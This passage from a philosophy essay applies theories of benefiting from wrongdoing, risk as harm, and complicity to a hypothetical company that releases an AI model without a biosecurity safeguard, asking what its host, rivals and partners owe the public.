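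Duus-Otterström thinks the need to bring people up to a decent minimum easily outweighs these reasons. That concedes much of Knight's point in the cases Knight cares about most, such as global poverty, but it still leaves a reason to favour the victim when the candidates are about equally badly off.

### A comparison with strict liability

The objection that innocent people should not have to pay applies to strict liability as well as to the beneficiary pays principle. Under strict liability, people owe compensation for harm they cause even if they took every precaution. Couto (2018), in *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability*, compares the two principles using a road accident. Elisabeth pushes Betty in front of a motorcycle and flees the country. The rider, Adam, was not careless, but he badly injures Betty. Betty misses the final interview for a job she would have won, and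 Jennifer gets it instead. Adam owes Betty compensation under strict liability, and Jennifer owes it under the beneficiary pays principle, though neither is to blame. Anyone who thinks Adam owes Betty something therefore can't excuse Jennifer merely because she did nothing wrong.

Couto rejects the argument that Jennifer should be charged because leaving the whole loss with Betty would be worse. Even if that is worse, the same argument would equally justify charging the public, or everyone who shares Betty's birthday. A defender of the principle has to show that a beneficiary has some special connection to the wrong.

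Couto's own suggestion builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. The reason not to injure Betty becomes a reason to do the next best thing, which is to repair the injury. If the wrongdoer is gone, Couto suggests, that reason may pass to the person who holds the gain. She tests the idea with a story in which terrorists arrange that, if they injure enough victims, ten random people will be sent cheques for €10,000. Someone who received a cheque and then met one of the victims would surely feel they owed the victim at least a justification for keeping it.

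The story is persuasive, but the terrorists meant the cheques to be part of the attack, so it is better evidence about planned gains than accidental ones. Couto also accepts that her argument ultimately rests on judgements about such cases. She concludes only that people who accept this defence of strict liability have a good initial reason to accept the beneficiary pays principle too.

### Birch's switched customers

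Birch's gain resembles another of Barry and Wiens's cases, Forced Purchase. Bill steals John's car, and John buys a replacement that Susan has advertised. Susan would not have made the sale without the theft, but she gave John a car for his money and holds nothing he has a claim to, so she owes him nothing. Birch's new customers also got what they paid for. Most of the people the pathogen harmed were probably never customers of either company, so the link between Birch's money and their losses is even weaker.

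Butt would probably agree, as would Goodin and Barry. Alder's wrong was complete when it released the model without the safeguard. Birch earned its money only because customers later heard about the problem, decided to leave Alder and chose Birch over its competitors. Butt's limit to automatic effects is meant to exclude such knock-on changes in what people buy. Birch also profited from people abandoning the dangerous model, not from their using it.

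A wider version of the principle might still apply to Birch. Duus-Otterström discusses a country that unjustly invades another and destroys its oil facilities, so that a third country earns more from its own oil. Critics of applying the principle this widely think the third country owes nothing, because the two exporters merely sell in the same market. Duus-Otterström disagrees, because the extra revenue would otherwise have gone to the invaded country. But Birch's $60 million would otherwise have gone to Alder, the wrongdoer. Giving the money to whoever would otherwise have had it would mean paying Alder for its own unsafe release.

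The result could be different if the business had come from a victim. If Hugging Face's users had moved to a competing platform after OpenAI's models broke in, that platform would have earned money that Hugging Face lost. On Duus-Otterström's view, the platform would have had some reason to pass that money on. Under Barry and Wiens's test, the answer would depend on whether Hugging Face had a claim that such an attack not distort the competition for users. They leave open a similar question about a company that gains market share after a competitor's hostile takeover of a third firm.

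Birch may not be a beneficiary if it lost $80 million to Alder's early release and then recovered $60 million. On the usual definition, a person benefits from an event only if it leaves them better off than they would otherwise have been. Butt's argument depends on this definition, because Birch could not pay the victims anything without ending up worse off than if Alder had released nothing. In a similar example from Couto, a stone thrown into a garden also damages the garden next door. The neighbor finds a piece of gold that just makes up for her losses, and she owes nothing to the main victim. On a looser definition, also found in the literature, Birch benefits because it holds $60 million that the wrong produced. Birch would then have to pay for a wrong that cost it money, which is a good reason to prefer the usual definition.

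### Cedar's revenue share

Cedar took 20% of every sale of the unsafe model. Each sale gave someone the model without the safeguard, so Cedar earned more as Alder spread the danger more widely. No one had to make a further choice in Cedar's favour for it to be paid. Its revenue share is therefore much harder to call incidental than Birch's new business.

Even so, the man who went to Harvard got a place that would otherwise have gone to the victim, whereas Cedar's $100 million never belonged to the people who fell ill and would not have reached them if Alder had behaved well. Their injuries added nothing to Alder's assets, so John's claim in Unwanted Car has no clear parallel here. Cedar also had a contract with Alder, and Barry and Wiens exempt money that pays off a genuine debt. Duus-Otterström's weak restitution gives the victims little support either, since without the unsafe release Alder's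 customers would have kept their money.

The better argument for a duty follows No Promotion and a related case about sweatshops. Barry and Wiens argue that people who buy cheap clothes, even if they are innocently unaware of how the clothes were made, owe something to the workers who made them, because the low prices come from violating the workers' claims to decent pay and conditions. The public may likewise have a claim that companies not sell AI models without the safeguards that the models' foreseeable dangers require. If so, the extra revenue from skipping a safeguard comes from violating that claim, and Cedar prolongs the harm if it keeps its share while the victims go uncompensated. Someone who thinks the public has no such claim will reject this argument, but would also have trouble explaining what Alder did wrong.

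Knight would instead ask how much of Cedar's gain was unchosen luck, and Cedar chose to bet on Alder's sales when it signed the contract. He would also see no reason to favour the people Alder's model harmed over people who caught an equally severe infection naturally. This is the most troubling objection for anyone who wants Cedar's money to go to Alder's victims. Duus-Otterström probably has the best answer, that righting a wrong is a separate reason to pay its victims but not always the most important one.

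Cedar should give up $10 million if Alder could have released the model with the safeguard and $100 million if it could not, because the two cases have different baselines. Suppose Cedar thinks there is a 30% chance that the safeguard was not ready. Under an extension of Goodin and Barry's probability rule, Cedar should give up 30% of $100 million plus 70% of $10 million, or $37 million. Cedar could deduct what it spent on hosting those sales, because money that only covered its costs did not leave it better off.

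If Cedar gave up the full $100 million, it would cover a thousandth of the damage. On Goodin and Barry's view, Cedar would then owe nothing more as an innocent beneficiary, and the victims would have to seek the remaining $99.9 billion from Alder, anyone complicit in the release, and the public.

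## Gains from a release that has created risk but harmed no one yet

In 999 cases out of 1,000, nobody uses Alder's model to spread a pathogen. Cedar still collects its $100 million, but it has no one to compensate because no one has fallen ill. Philosophers who write about benefiting from wrongs usually start with a victim, such as John, who lost his car to a thief, but an unsafe AI release may create a danger without ever harming anyone.

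What Cedar owes in those 999 cases depends partly on whether Alder wronged people just by putting them at risk. Cedar may be complicit if it knew before the release that Alder had skipped tests, but suppose for now that it found out only afterward.

### Whether risk is itself a harm

Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, describes a woman who goes into her sleeping housemate's room, plays one round of Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the housemate, and never does it again. No bullet fires. If the housemate finds out, she may be terrified or move out, which are ordinary harms, but she may never know. Bowen assumes that the act matters morally and asks whether this is because the risk itself harmed the housemate.

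Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, raises the same question about a driver who speeds down a street where children are playing and a doctor who operates after drinking. She thinks the risk harms people even if nobody gets hurt. As Bowen explains her argument, people want not to be at risk, and frustrating that desire makes their lives go worse.

Bowen doubts that frustrating people's desire to avoid risk makes them worse off. Suppose two people each want an apple. One can reach it from the ground, while the other needs a ladder, so she wants one too and finds one nearby. Both get the apple, and the second person isn't better off just because she also got the ladder she wanted. Similarly, people want to avoid risk mainly because they don't want to get hurt, so someone who escapes unhurt has got what she really wanted.

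Adding up the harms creates a harder problem for Finkelstein. Suppose two people receive the same electric shock, which does 100 units of harm. One had faced a 50% chance of it and the other a 25% chance. If the risk is a separate harm in proportion to its probability, the first person suffers 150 units in total and the second 125. Finkelstein replies that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so both suffer 100. Bowen answers that the risk had already done 50 units of harm to the first person and 25 to the second, so the shock itself must have done 50 and 75. It is hard to see why the same shock should do less harm to the person who was more likely to get it.

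If Finkelstein is right, Alder has already harmed everyone the pathogen could reach, and Cedar has gained from a wrong done to billions of people. On the simplest measure, the harm so far is the expected harm, which is a 1/1,000 chance of $100 billion in harm, or $100 million. Divided among 8 billion people, that is about 1.25 cents each, and sending each person that amount would cost more than the payment itself.

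The total expected harm happens to equal Cedar's revenue share, but it measures the danger Alder created, while Cedar's gain limits what Cedar could owe as an innocent beneficiary. If Cedar had earned only $20 million, it would owe at most $20 million, even though the danger was just as great.

### Whether risk wrongs people by taking away their options

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that putting people at risk reduces their autonomy. He compares it to setting a trap on a path, which takes away other people's option of walking there safely even if they don't know about the trap and never go that way. He develops the idea in his book *Imposing Risk* (2017). On his account, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people he endangered, even though they suffered no injury, fear or property damage. Oberdiek is willing to call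 their loss of options a "nonmaterial harm", so he disagrees with Finkelstein mainly about what they have lost.

Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, gives a case that the trap doesn't explain. A surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. It could kill him at any time, but none of his choices makes this more likely than any other. In an example from an earlier Jotwell review of Oberdiek's article, someone secretly points a revolver at a woman during dinner, pulls the trigger and finds the chamber empty. The question is what she has lost, since she has all the options she had before once the danger is over.

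Alder's release resembles the sponge more than the trap. Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who lives and works in a city, but a pathogen could reach people wherever they went. His account therefore does not explain well what is wrong with the release. Alder may still have violated a right not to be put at unjustified risk. Bowen's conclusion is compatible with this, since he denies that risk is a harm but still thinks it matters morally.

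A right against every risk would forbid driving and most other useful activities. Holm (2016) examines this objection in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. Oberdiek would permit a risk if nobody could reasonably reject the principle that allows it. Simons objects that this leaves the threshold vague, but Alder isn't a borderline case, because it left out a safeguard that the model's foreseeable dangers made necessary.

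A figure like 1 in 1,000 also depends on the group used to calculate it. A man's chance of dying in a car crash changes if we count him among actors born in Indiana instead of American men, and a new AI model has no obvious group to belong to. Oberdiek proposes judging a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have gathered before acting. By that standard, Alder can't defend itself by saying it knew of no danger, because it skipped the tests that might have found one.

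If the public has this right, Barry and Wiens's test of sustaining wrongful harm could apply to Cedar before anyone gets ill, because they count a violated right as wrongful harm even if it leaves nobody worse off. They expect those who profit from a practice that violates people's rights to compensate the victims or work to reform the practice. Cedar could therefore meet its duty by helping to get the safeguard installed.

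The test fits Cedar's future income better than the money it already has, because that money does nothing to keep the safeguard out of Alder's model. Barry and Wiens also discuss a man who learns, just as his firm offers him a promotion, that its promotion process discriminates against women. They think he should refuse the promotion even if refusing sets back his career and another man will take the job. Cedar is in a similar position with each new payment once it knows the safeguard is missing.

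### Whether only the outcome matters

Many people would say that a near miss leaves no one worse off, so no one has a complaint. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson came close to this view. According to Bowen, she thought people had no right against risk as such. Simons says she judged what a person ought to have done by the actual facts, including those that emerge only later.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry takes a more limited position. He replies to Finkelstein that people can prefer almost anything, so some may not mind a particular risk. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends a theory that makes people liable for imposing risk, and reports that Perry has criticised such theories as incompatible with central features of negligence law. But Bowen cites Perry's later work in support of a right against risk, so Perry can deny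 that risk is a harm without thinking that only outcomes matter.

People mostly can't sue for negligence until they have been harmed. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Ronen Perry, 2022) describes Michael Buckley, a railway pipe fitter whose employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He had no symptoms, and in 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected his claims for his fear of cancer and the cost of medical checks. Adar and Perry say he couldn't even have used negligence law to stop the exposure while it was happening. They think this is unfair because the employer had already wronged him, and they would let people sue over unreasonable risks before anyone gets hurt.

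The main weakness of judging only by outcomes is that nobody knows the outcome when deciding what to do. As Fried argues in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), requiring harm can't separate good risks from bad ones, because all the activities in question might hurt someone. Alder has to decide today whether to release the model, so it can't use a rule that depends on whether there is an epidemic next year.

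Making Alder pay only after harm occurs also gives it little reason to be careful. If Alder has $1 billion to pay damages with, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all of it costs the company $1 million on average, while the expected harm to everyone else is $100 million. Adar and Perry accept that liability for actual harm may often be enough to make people take precautions, but it wouldn't be enough here.

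If people become victims only when they are harmed, Cedar owes nobody compensation yet and has at most a duty to prevent harm. The size of that duty depends on what Cedar can do and how much it would cost. Cedar's $100 million matters only because it helps pay for prevention, so Cedar would have the same duty if it had earned the money selling office software. As Alder's host, though, Cedar can do more to prevent harm than a rival such as Birch.

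### Giving up the money when there is no one to pay

Goodin and Barry thought the man whose father bribed Harvard should give up his gain even if a fire had destroyed the record of whom he displaced. Barry and Wiens set aside cases in which the victim is gone, and they also set aside any duty simply to give up a gain. If Cedar must give up its $100 million, it could spend the money on reducing the danger or hold it for future victims. It could also stop taking any more money.

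Suppose Cedar spends $30 million on building the missing safeguard and watching for misuse, and this halves the chance of disaster to 1 in 2,000. The spending is worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million. If removing the rest of the risk would cost another $80 million, a duty to prevent harm wouldn't require it, because that is more than the $50 million in expected harm it would avoid. A duty to give up the whole gain would still require Cedar to spend the remaining $70 million, perhaps by paying for defences against other pathogens.

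Alder might then leave out safeguards in future because it expects its partners to pay for them. Cedar should therefore claim the $30 million back from Alder if it can.

Holding the whole $100 million in reserve does much less good than spending part of it on prevention. Victims would need the reserve in only one case out of 1,000, and it would then cover a thousandth of the damage. On average, the reserve would pay victims $100,000, while spending $30 million on prevention would avoid $50 million in harm. A reserve becomes more useful if many companies pool their money, since 1,000 contributions of $100 million would cover one disaster of this size.

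Giving up the income helps only if it also reduces the danger. Suppose Cedar learns about the missing safeguard when it has earned half its money and half of the risk is still to come. If no one else would host the model, Cedar could take it down and prevent $50 million in expected harm, but would lose $50 million in revenue. If Alder can move to another host the next day, the danger stays the same and a competitor gets the revenue. If Cedar kept hosting the model and waived its 20% share, Alder would make even more from the unsafe release.

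On these numbers, Cedar should start with prevention. Barry and Wiens would probably still want it to refuse further payments, even if another host took its place. But refusing would protect nobody in that case, whereas Cedar could spend the payments on the safeguard. This is a good reason for Cedar to keep hosting briefly while it installs the safeguard, but not if Alder refuses to allow the installation.

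These figures assume that the safeguard wasn't ready at release. If Alder could have included it, Cedar's gain from the missing safeguard is only $10 million, a third of what the $30 million programme needs. A duty based on benefiting would require Cedar to pay no more than that, but a duty to prevent harm might require more, because its limit doesn't depend on what Cedar earned.

### If the danger passes

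Suppose Alder adds the safeguard after a year, nobody has misused the model, and Cedar has done nothing and kept its $100 million. Does Cedar owe less because it was lucky?

Philosophers use the term moral luck for cases in which chance seems to affect how we should judge someone. In *Negligent Wrongs*, Keating quotes a story by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron about two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both take their eyes off the road for a moment. Fate hits a motorcyclist and Fortune hits nobody. Fortune was just as careless, but only Fate has to pay damages, which makes sense if damages are meant to compensate the motorcyclist.

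Luck affects Cedar's duties in a similar way. Because no epidemic made anyone ill or killed anyone, Cedar has no such harm to compensate. But its duty to prevent harm depended on what it could have known during the year, and the good result doesn't show that there was no risk. Otherwise, as Bowen suggests in a similar context, every risk would have been either 100% or zero, depending on whether disaster followed.

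Finkelstein's view implies that being at risk has already harmed people, so the good result doesn't cancel what Cedar owes. If Alder violated a right, the new safeguard ends the violation but doesn't make up for the year before it. Barry and Wiens would let the men at the law firm keep their promotions once the firm has both reformed its practices and compensated the women. By analogy, Cedar could keep its gain only if Alder also made amends for the year, perhaps by paying for public protection against pathogens. Someone who cares only about outcomes would let Cedar keep everything.

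That last answer would reward Cedar for waiting. If it had spent $30 million on the safeguard when it learned about the problem, it would have done its part. Instead, it saved the money and left the public in danger for longer. By Gardner's reasoning, which Couto used, Cedar should now do the next best thing, which is to spend the $30 million on making the next release safer, since it can no longer make last year's safer.

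## When a beneficiary becomes complicit

The $100 million limit on what Cedar owes the victims applies only if Cedar is innocent. If it was complicit in Alder's release, meaning that it shares responsibility for the wrong, Goodin and Barry would put it next in line to pay after Alder, however much it had gained. Cedar may have been complicit, because it knew before the release that Alder had skipped tests.

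A company that innocently gains from another company's wrong can come to share responsibility for it in small steps. It learns about the wrong, keeps a gain it could have refused, and starts making plans that depend on it. Later it may encourage the wrongdoer or help directly. Most people would excuse a company that had only just learned about the wrong and blame one that had helped, but the steps in between are harder to judge.

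### Keeping a gain the company could refuse

Learning about a wrong changes what a company should do next, but it can't make the company complicit in a wrong that is already finished. If Cedar first hears about the skipped tests in June, it isn't complicit in the decision Alder made in January. But when Cedar hosts the model in July, it does so knowing that tests were skipped.

The political theorist Avia Pasternak argued in 2014 that people who choose to benefit from a wrong owe its victims more than people who couldn't help benefiting. She accepts the beneficiary pays principle but adds a penalty for voluntary beneficiaries because, in her view, they have breached a duty not to take advantage of a wrong at someone else's expense. If Cedar's contract allowed it to stop hosting, it would owe its gain plus something extra for the months it knowingly continued.

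Birch also chose its gain, since it could have turned away Alder's former customers. But some of them might then have gone back to the dangerous model, so penalizing every voluntary gain would encourage Birch to do something worse for the public. Pasternak's reason for the penalty supports a narrower rule that covers only gains made at the victims' expense. It would apply to Cedar's revenue share but not to Birch's new business.

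A penalty would only be for how Cedar treated the money. It would not mean that Cedar shared responsibility for Alder's decision to skip the tests.

### Planning around the wrong

Goodin and Pasternak (2016), in *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing*, reject the usual assumption that beneficiaries are innocent if they neither contributed to a wrong nor could have avoided gaining from it. They argue that some of these beneficiaries intend to benefit in wrongful ways, and that they do wrong by forming and acting on that intention.

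Only some intentions to profit from wrongdoing make a beneficiary complicit. A glazier near a football ground might hire extra staff on match days because fans often break windows. He expects other people to do wrong and plans to earn money from it, but few people would blame him. Suppose he then overhears some fans arranging to smash up the high street, and doesn't phone the police because he has already paid for the glass. His plan has given him a reason to let the wrong go ahead, and he has acted on it.

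One way to tell a beneficiary from a complicit company is to ask what the company would do if it could easily stop the wrong. If Cedar has merely forecast revenue from Alder's model, it can revise the forecast when Alder withdraws the model. But if Cedar has borrowed $80 million against that revenue, its managers may argue against a withdrawal or withhold an engineer's warning. By Goodin and Pasternak's reasoning, withholding the warning would be wrong even if Alder would have ignored it. That would be Cedar's own wrong, and theories of complicity differ on whether it would also make Cedar responsible for Alder's.

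### Whether an accomplice has to make a difference

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner begins with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a courageous person may have to let the lie come into the world, but not through him. The remark seems to imply that people can be implicated in a wrong that would have happened whatever they did. Gardner concludes that a wrong can't come through someone who had no effect on it.

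For Gardner, both the wrongdoer and the accomplice affect the world, but the accomplice does so through what the wrongdoer does. A parent who leaves a toddler locked in the house without food for a month has killed her, but a parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning her is at most complicit, because the poisoner did the killing.

The second parent did nothing, so Gardner evidently counts omissions. He thinks preventing wrongs is everyone's concern, whoever would commit them. Only the person who made a promise can keep it, but other people may have just as much reason to remind or help her. Similarly, only Alder can fulfil its duty to release its model safely, but Cedar and Birch may have good reason to see that it does.

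This seems to make everyone an accomplice to every wrong they could have prevented. Gardner answers that people can usually control their own conduct better than other people's, so giving equal attention to both would waste effort. Failing to prevent a wrong therefore often doesn't make someone complicit, but it can if they know what is happening and can easily step in.

Unnecessary help is a harder case for Gardner. Suppose a man lends tools to a burglar who would have broken into the house without them. Gardner still counts the lender as an accomplice if the tools actually helped, and he rejects the arms dealer's excuse that somebody else would have made the sale. Help that has no effect on the wrongdoer is only a failed attempt at complicity, though the attempt may still be wrong.

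Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that an accomplice doesn't have to affect the crime. He discusses Larkin, a New Zealander who overheard some men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. Larkin went and kept watch outside without telling them, and ran when someone else shouted that the police had arrived. An appeal court found that the burglary was already over when he got there, so he was only an accessory after the fact. But Kutz argues that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been an accomplice even if his watching had changed nothing.

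Kutz's other main example is Tally, an Alabama judge whose brothers-in-law were hunting a man to kill him. Tally sent a telegram telling the operator not to deliver a warning to the victim. In 1894 a court held that Tally was complicit if he had deprived the man of a single chance of life, even if nobody could show that the man would have used it. Kutz agrees that Tally was responsible but thinks that saying he caused the death stretches the idea of a cause. If the man would have died anyway, the telegram was help the killers didn't need, like a spare rifle.

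In Kutz's view, all accomplices have a state of mind directed at both their own conduct and the wrongdoer's, but their acts must also be of a kind that could help or encourage. Someone who says hello to a murderer on his way to the crime isn't an accomplice, even though the greeting makes a small difference to the world.

Kutz developed the argument about the US government lawyers who wrote memos clearing the way for the abuse of detainees after 2001. Officials would probably have gone ahead with much of the abuse without the memos, and some of it may have happened before the lawyers wrote them. He still thinks the torture morally taints the lawyers who tried to give it legal cover. An outside firm that approved Alder's release after Alder had decided on it would be in a similar position.

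*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) defends the causal view against Kutz. It argues that someone can help cause an event that would have happened without them, so cases of unnecessary help don't show that accomplices need no causal role. It also argues that when we hold someone to account for an event, we assume that their actions and intentions help to explain why it happened. Without that assumption, it is hard to see what we would be blaming them for.

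The dispute matters less for Cedar than it would for a second host that agreed to stand by in case Cedar's data centre failed. Alder's model runs on Cedar's machines, so Cedar has actually helped, even if another host was waiting to take over. If the data centre never failed and the standby arrangement didn't embolden Alder, Kutz could still count the second host as an accomplice, while Gardner would say it had only been ready to help.

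### Whether an accomplice has to join in

Kutz (2000) explained complicity by a "participatory intention", meaning an intention to do one's part in something that people do together. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that this asks for too much, because it confuses participating in a project with contributing to it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop, and a country can lend warships to another country at war without entering the war itself.

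They set three minimum conditions for complicity:

1. The person contributes to someone else's wrong, and does so neither involuntarily nor by accident.
2. The person knows that the act contributes, or is at fault for not knowing.
3. The person knows that what the other party is doing is wrong, or is at fault for not knowing.

A person can be complicit in a wrong without wanting it to happen. If Sam asks for a match and says he will use it to kill someone, anyone who gives it to him is complicit, even if they only meant to give him a match.

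Cedar might say that it had no part in skipping the tests and would have preferred Alder to run them. It sold Alder computing power, as it does to thousands of other customers. If complicity requires a participatory intention, whether Cedar is complicit depends on how we describe what the two companies did together. Cedar meant to do its part in releasing the model, but not in releasing it untested. Lepora and Goodin's account doesn't depend on that description, because Cedar meets all three of their conditions whatever it hoped Alder would do.

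Lepora and Goodin's account suits business partnerships better than a theory that requires shared aims, which would excuse most companies because they seldom want their partners to hurt anyone. But its minimum conditions cover a great many people. An electricity supplier that has read about the skipped tests and keeps Cedar's data centre running would also meet them. Lepora and Goodin accept this because they take complicity to mean only having a case to answer. The supplier might have a good answer, such as that cutting the power would also shut down hospitals' computers.

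Lepora and Goodin also disagree with Gardner about unnecessary help. They judge a contribution by what someone could have expected at the time, because morality is supposed to guide people before they act. A backup assassin is complicit even if the first assassin's shot kills the target, because the first gun might have jammed. On this point they are closer to Kutz, although they still require an act that could have contributed.

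### How much blame a contributor deserves

People use "complicity" for many kinds of involvement in a wrong. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, explains how the two philosophers distinguish them. The examples in the table involve Alder's release.

| Term | Meaning | Example | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connivance | Tacitly accepting a wrong | Cedar's engineers notice that tests are missing and say nothing | Complicity only if it helps to cause a wrong |
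| Condoning | Forgiving a wrong | An investor tells Alder afterwards that the tests didn't matter | Complicity only if it helps to cause a later wrong |
| Consorting | Keeping close company with a wrongdoer | A chip maker's chief executive keeps appearing at Alder's events | Complicity only if it helps to cause a wrong |
| Collaboration | Going along with the wrongdoer's plan | Cedar gets its servers ready for the release date Alder has set | Complicity |
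| Collusion | Sharing in a secret plan to do wrong | Cedar and Alder secretly agree to leave out the tests and carry out the release together | More than complicity |

If Cedar colluded with Alder, it would be more than complicit because it would be committing the wrong alongside Alder. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a précis of their book, Lepora and Goodin say that each such partner bears full responsibility for the outcome.

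For everyone else, blame comes in degrees. The summary gives their formula as:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is how responsible the contributor is, which depends on whether it acted voluntarily and what it knew or should have known. B is how bad the main wrong is, C is the size of the contribution, and S is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purposes. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a lot to the robbery, but R is zero because he had no real choice, so he deserves no blame.

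The size of the contribution depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. This is the share of the possible ways the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose there was a 60% chance that another host would have taken Alder's model if Cedar had refused. Cedar's hosting was then necessary in the other 40% of cases, so its centrality is 0.4.

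This example assumes that B is 10 for Alder's release, on an arbitrary scale, and that C is based on centrality alone, which is 0.4. Cedar acted freely and knew about the tests, so R is 1. If Cedar had no wish for Alder to skip them, S is 0 and Cedar's blame is 1 × 10 × 0.4, or 4. If Cedar wanted the tests skipped so that the model would go on sale sooner, S might be 2, which would raise the total to 6.

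Besides centrality, Lepora and Goodin ask how many chance events and other people's choices separate the contribution from the wrong, whether the contributor could still undo it, and whether the contributor helped to make the plan or only followed it. Cedar's hosting is very close to Alder's unsafe release. It is further from an attack with a pathogen, because an attacker would also have to decide to use the model and then succeed in growing the pathogen. Cedar is therefore more clearly complicit in exposing the public to danger than in any attack that follows.

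Ignorance lowers R only if Cedar had a good reason for it. Lepora and Goodin say that a person should have known something if it was possible to find out and worth the time and effort. If Alder's safety report left out biological testing, Cedar couldn't excuse itself by saying that nobody at Cedar had read it. But if Alder had forged convincing test results, Cedar might have had no way of knowing, in which case R would be zero.

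B measures how bad the wrong is, not how much the wrongdoer is to blame, so an accomplice can deserve more blame than the person it helps. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. Similarly, if Cedar had threatened to cut off the computing power Alder needed to survive unless Alder released the model that month, Cedar might deserve more blame than Alder. Alder would still deserve a lot of blame, because a commercial threat is much weaker than a threat to kill someone.

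These numbers are only as reliable as the judgements behind them, and the theory does not determine whether Alder's release should score 10 or 50. One reviewer, in *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, found the framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would help organisations think through their choices. The framework is most useful for comparing two companies involved in the same wrong, since B is then the same for both.

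A complicit act can still be the right one. In *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011), Lepora and Goodin discuss aid organisations that worked in camps run by perpetrators of the 1994 genocide, who used the refugees as human shields. An organisation that stayed might contribute to that wrong, but leaving could mean abandoning people who needed its help. Cedar could similarly defend hosting Alder's model while it installed the missing safeguard, although Cedar would still be contributing to an unsafe deployment.

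### Rivals that gained but did not help

Birch, as first described, is not complicit on any of these theories. It won its customers after Alder had released the model, and it neither helped Alder nor meant to. At most, its own safe releases put Alder under pressure to hurry, and an example in the summary of Lepora and Goodin's book suggests that Birch need not be to blame for that. In the example, a researcher who improves facial recognition contributes to the harm that others later do with it, but she may deserve no blame.

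Some writers use "complicity" more broadly. In 2001, Clapham and Jerbi discussed "beneficial complicity", in which a company benefits from human rights abuses that someone else commits. If that covers every company that benefits, Birch's $60 million makes it complicit.

The obvious objection is that Birch contributed nothing. Mellema (2016) argues in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* that an accomplice must perform a contributing action, and Lepora and Goodin likewise exclude acts that could have had no effect on the wrong. Even the old legal category of accessory after the fact required more than benefiting from the crime. Goodin and Barry quote the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who defined such an accessory as someone who knows about a felony and "receives, relieves, comforts, or assists the felon".

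Gardner is more willing to allow the wider use of "complicity". He imagines a country that builds its roads and ports with slave labour, and multinational companies that earn more because the infrastructure is cheap. He says these companies arguably compound the original wrong, and that people can call this complicity after the fact, although the term can mislead. His theory is about how wrongs come about, so it doesn't cover these companies.

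If the multinationals pay the government to use its slave-built ports, they give it a reason to build more the same way, so they contribute to further wrongs as well as benefiting from the existing ports. Cedar is in a similar position because it earns its revenue share by hosting the model. The multinationals and Cedar are complicit because of what they do for the wrongdoer, and they would be just as complicit if they lost money.

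Calling Birch complicit would also hide the difference between Birch and Cedar, which matters when deciding who should pay the victims. *Complicity as Political Rhetoric* describes how people who allege complicity soon disagree about what the word means. An accuser who said exactly what Birch did, such as accepting customers who left an unsafe product, would find it harder to make the accusation sound serious.

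Dogwood cited Alder's release as a reason to drop its own safeguard, and it is fully responsible for that decision as the company that made it. It can't be complicit in Alder's original release, which had already happened. But Lepora and Goodin point out that condoning a wrong can help sustain a practice and so contribute to a later wrong. If Dogwood tells regulators that Alder's approach is now normal in the industry, and this encourages Alder to release its next model without safeguards, Dogwood is complicit in that release.

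Kutz would, in some cases, hold people responsible for ratifying a wrong after the event. He would not punish someone merely for endorsing it in general terms, because people need to be able to speak freely. That reasoning would probably protect Dogwood's public approval of Alder, but not its decision to drop its own safeguard.

### Silence

Clapham and Jerbi also discussed silent complicity, in which a company knows about abuses and doesn't speak out. Under the causal theories, this counts as complicity only in some cases. Lepora and Goodin say that deliberately overlooking a wrong may have no effect on it, and is then something less than complicity. It becomes complicity if the wrongdoer learns that nobody will report him and commits another crime as a result.

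This can seem too lenient. Suppose five people watch a manager sexually harass a colleague and none of them objects. Many people would call all five complicit, even if the manager would have ignored any objection and none of them wanted to help him. One reply is that their silence probably had an effect, because it showed the manager he could carry on. If it had no effect, the five may still have failed in a duty to support their colleague, but they could fail in that duty without sharing responsibility for the harassment.

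Kutz gives a different reason why silence can make someone complicit. He describes a guard who deliberately fails to sound the alarm while a burglar steals something. The guard is complicit because he intends his inaction to help the burglar. A guard who had fallen asleep would have made the same difference to the burglary without being an accomplice.

We can conclude little from a company's silence until we know what speaking up might have achieved and why the company kept quiet. Cedar's engineers noticed that tests were missing and could have raised the matter before the release with Alder, which needed Cedar's servers. Their silence is easier to call complicity than that of an office supplier who heard a rumour about the tests and had nobody to tell.

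### If Birch waits for the scandal

Suppose that, just after the release, Birch's testers find a flaw in Alder's model that Alder doesn't know about. It reliably lets users get help growing a pathogen. Birch's managers expect a journalist to discover it within a few months, and they think the scandal will bring Birch $60 million in new business. If they report the flaw, Alder could fix it before anyone hears about it. The managers start hiring sales staff and tell the testers to keep quiet.

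Birch already had a duty to report a flaw like this even if it stood to gain nothing. If a report costing $200,000 had a 25% chance of leading Alder to remove the danger, staying silent increased the public's expected harm by $25 million. Birch may now share responsibility for the danger as well as having failed to help.

On Gardner's view, whether Birch is complicit depends on what its report would have done. Birch was very well placed to step in, because nobody else knew about the flaw. If Alder would have fixed the flaw in response to the report, Birch is complicit in the unsafe deployment from then on. If Alder and every public authority would have ignored the report, Birch's silence made no difference and Birch isn't complicit. But nobody can find out which is true, because Birch never sent the report, so Birch would benefit from a doubt it created.

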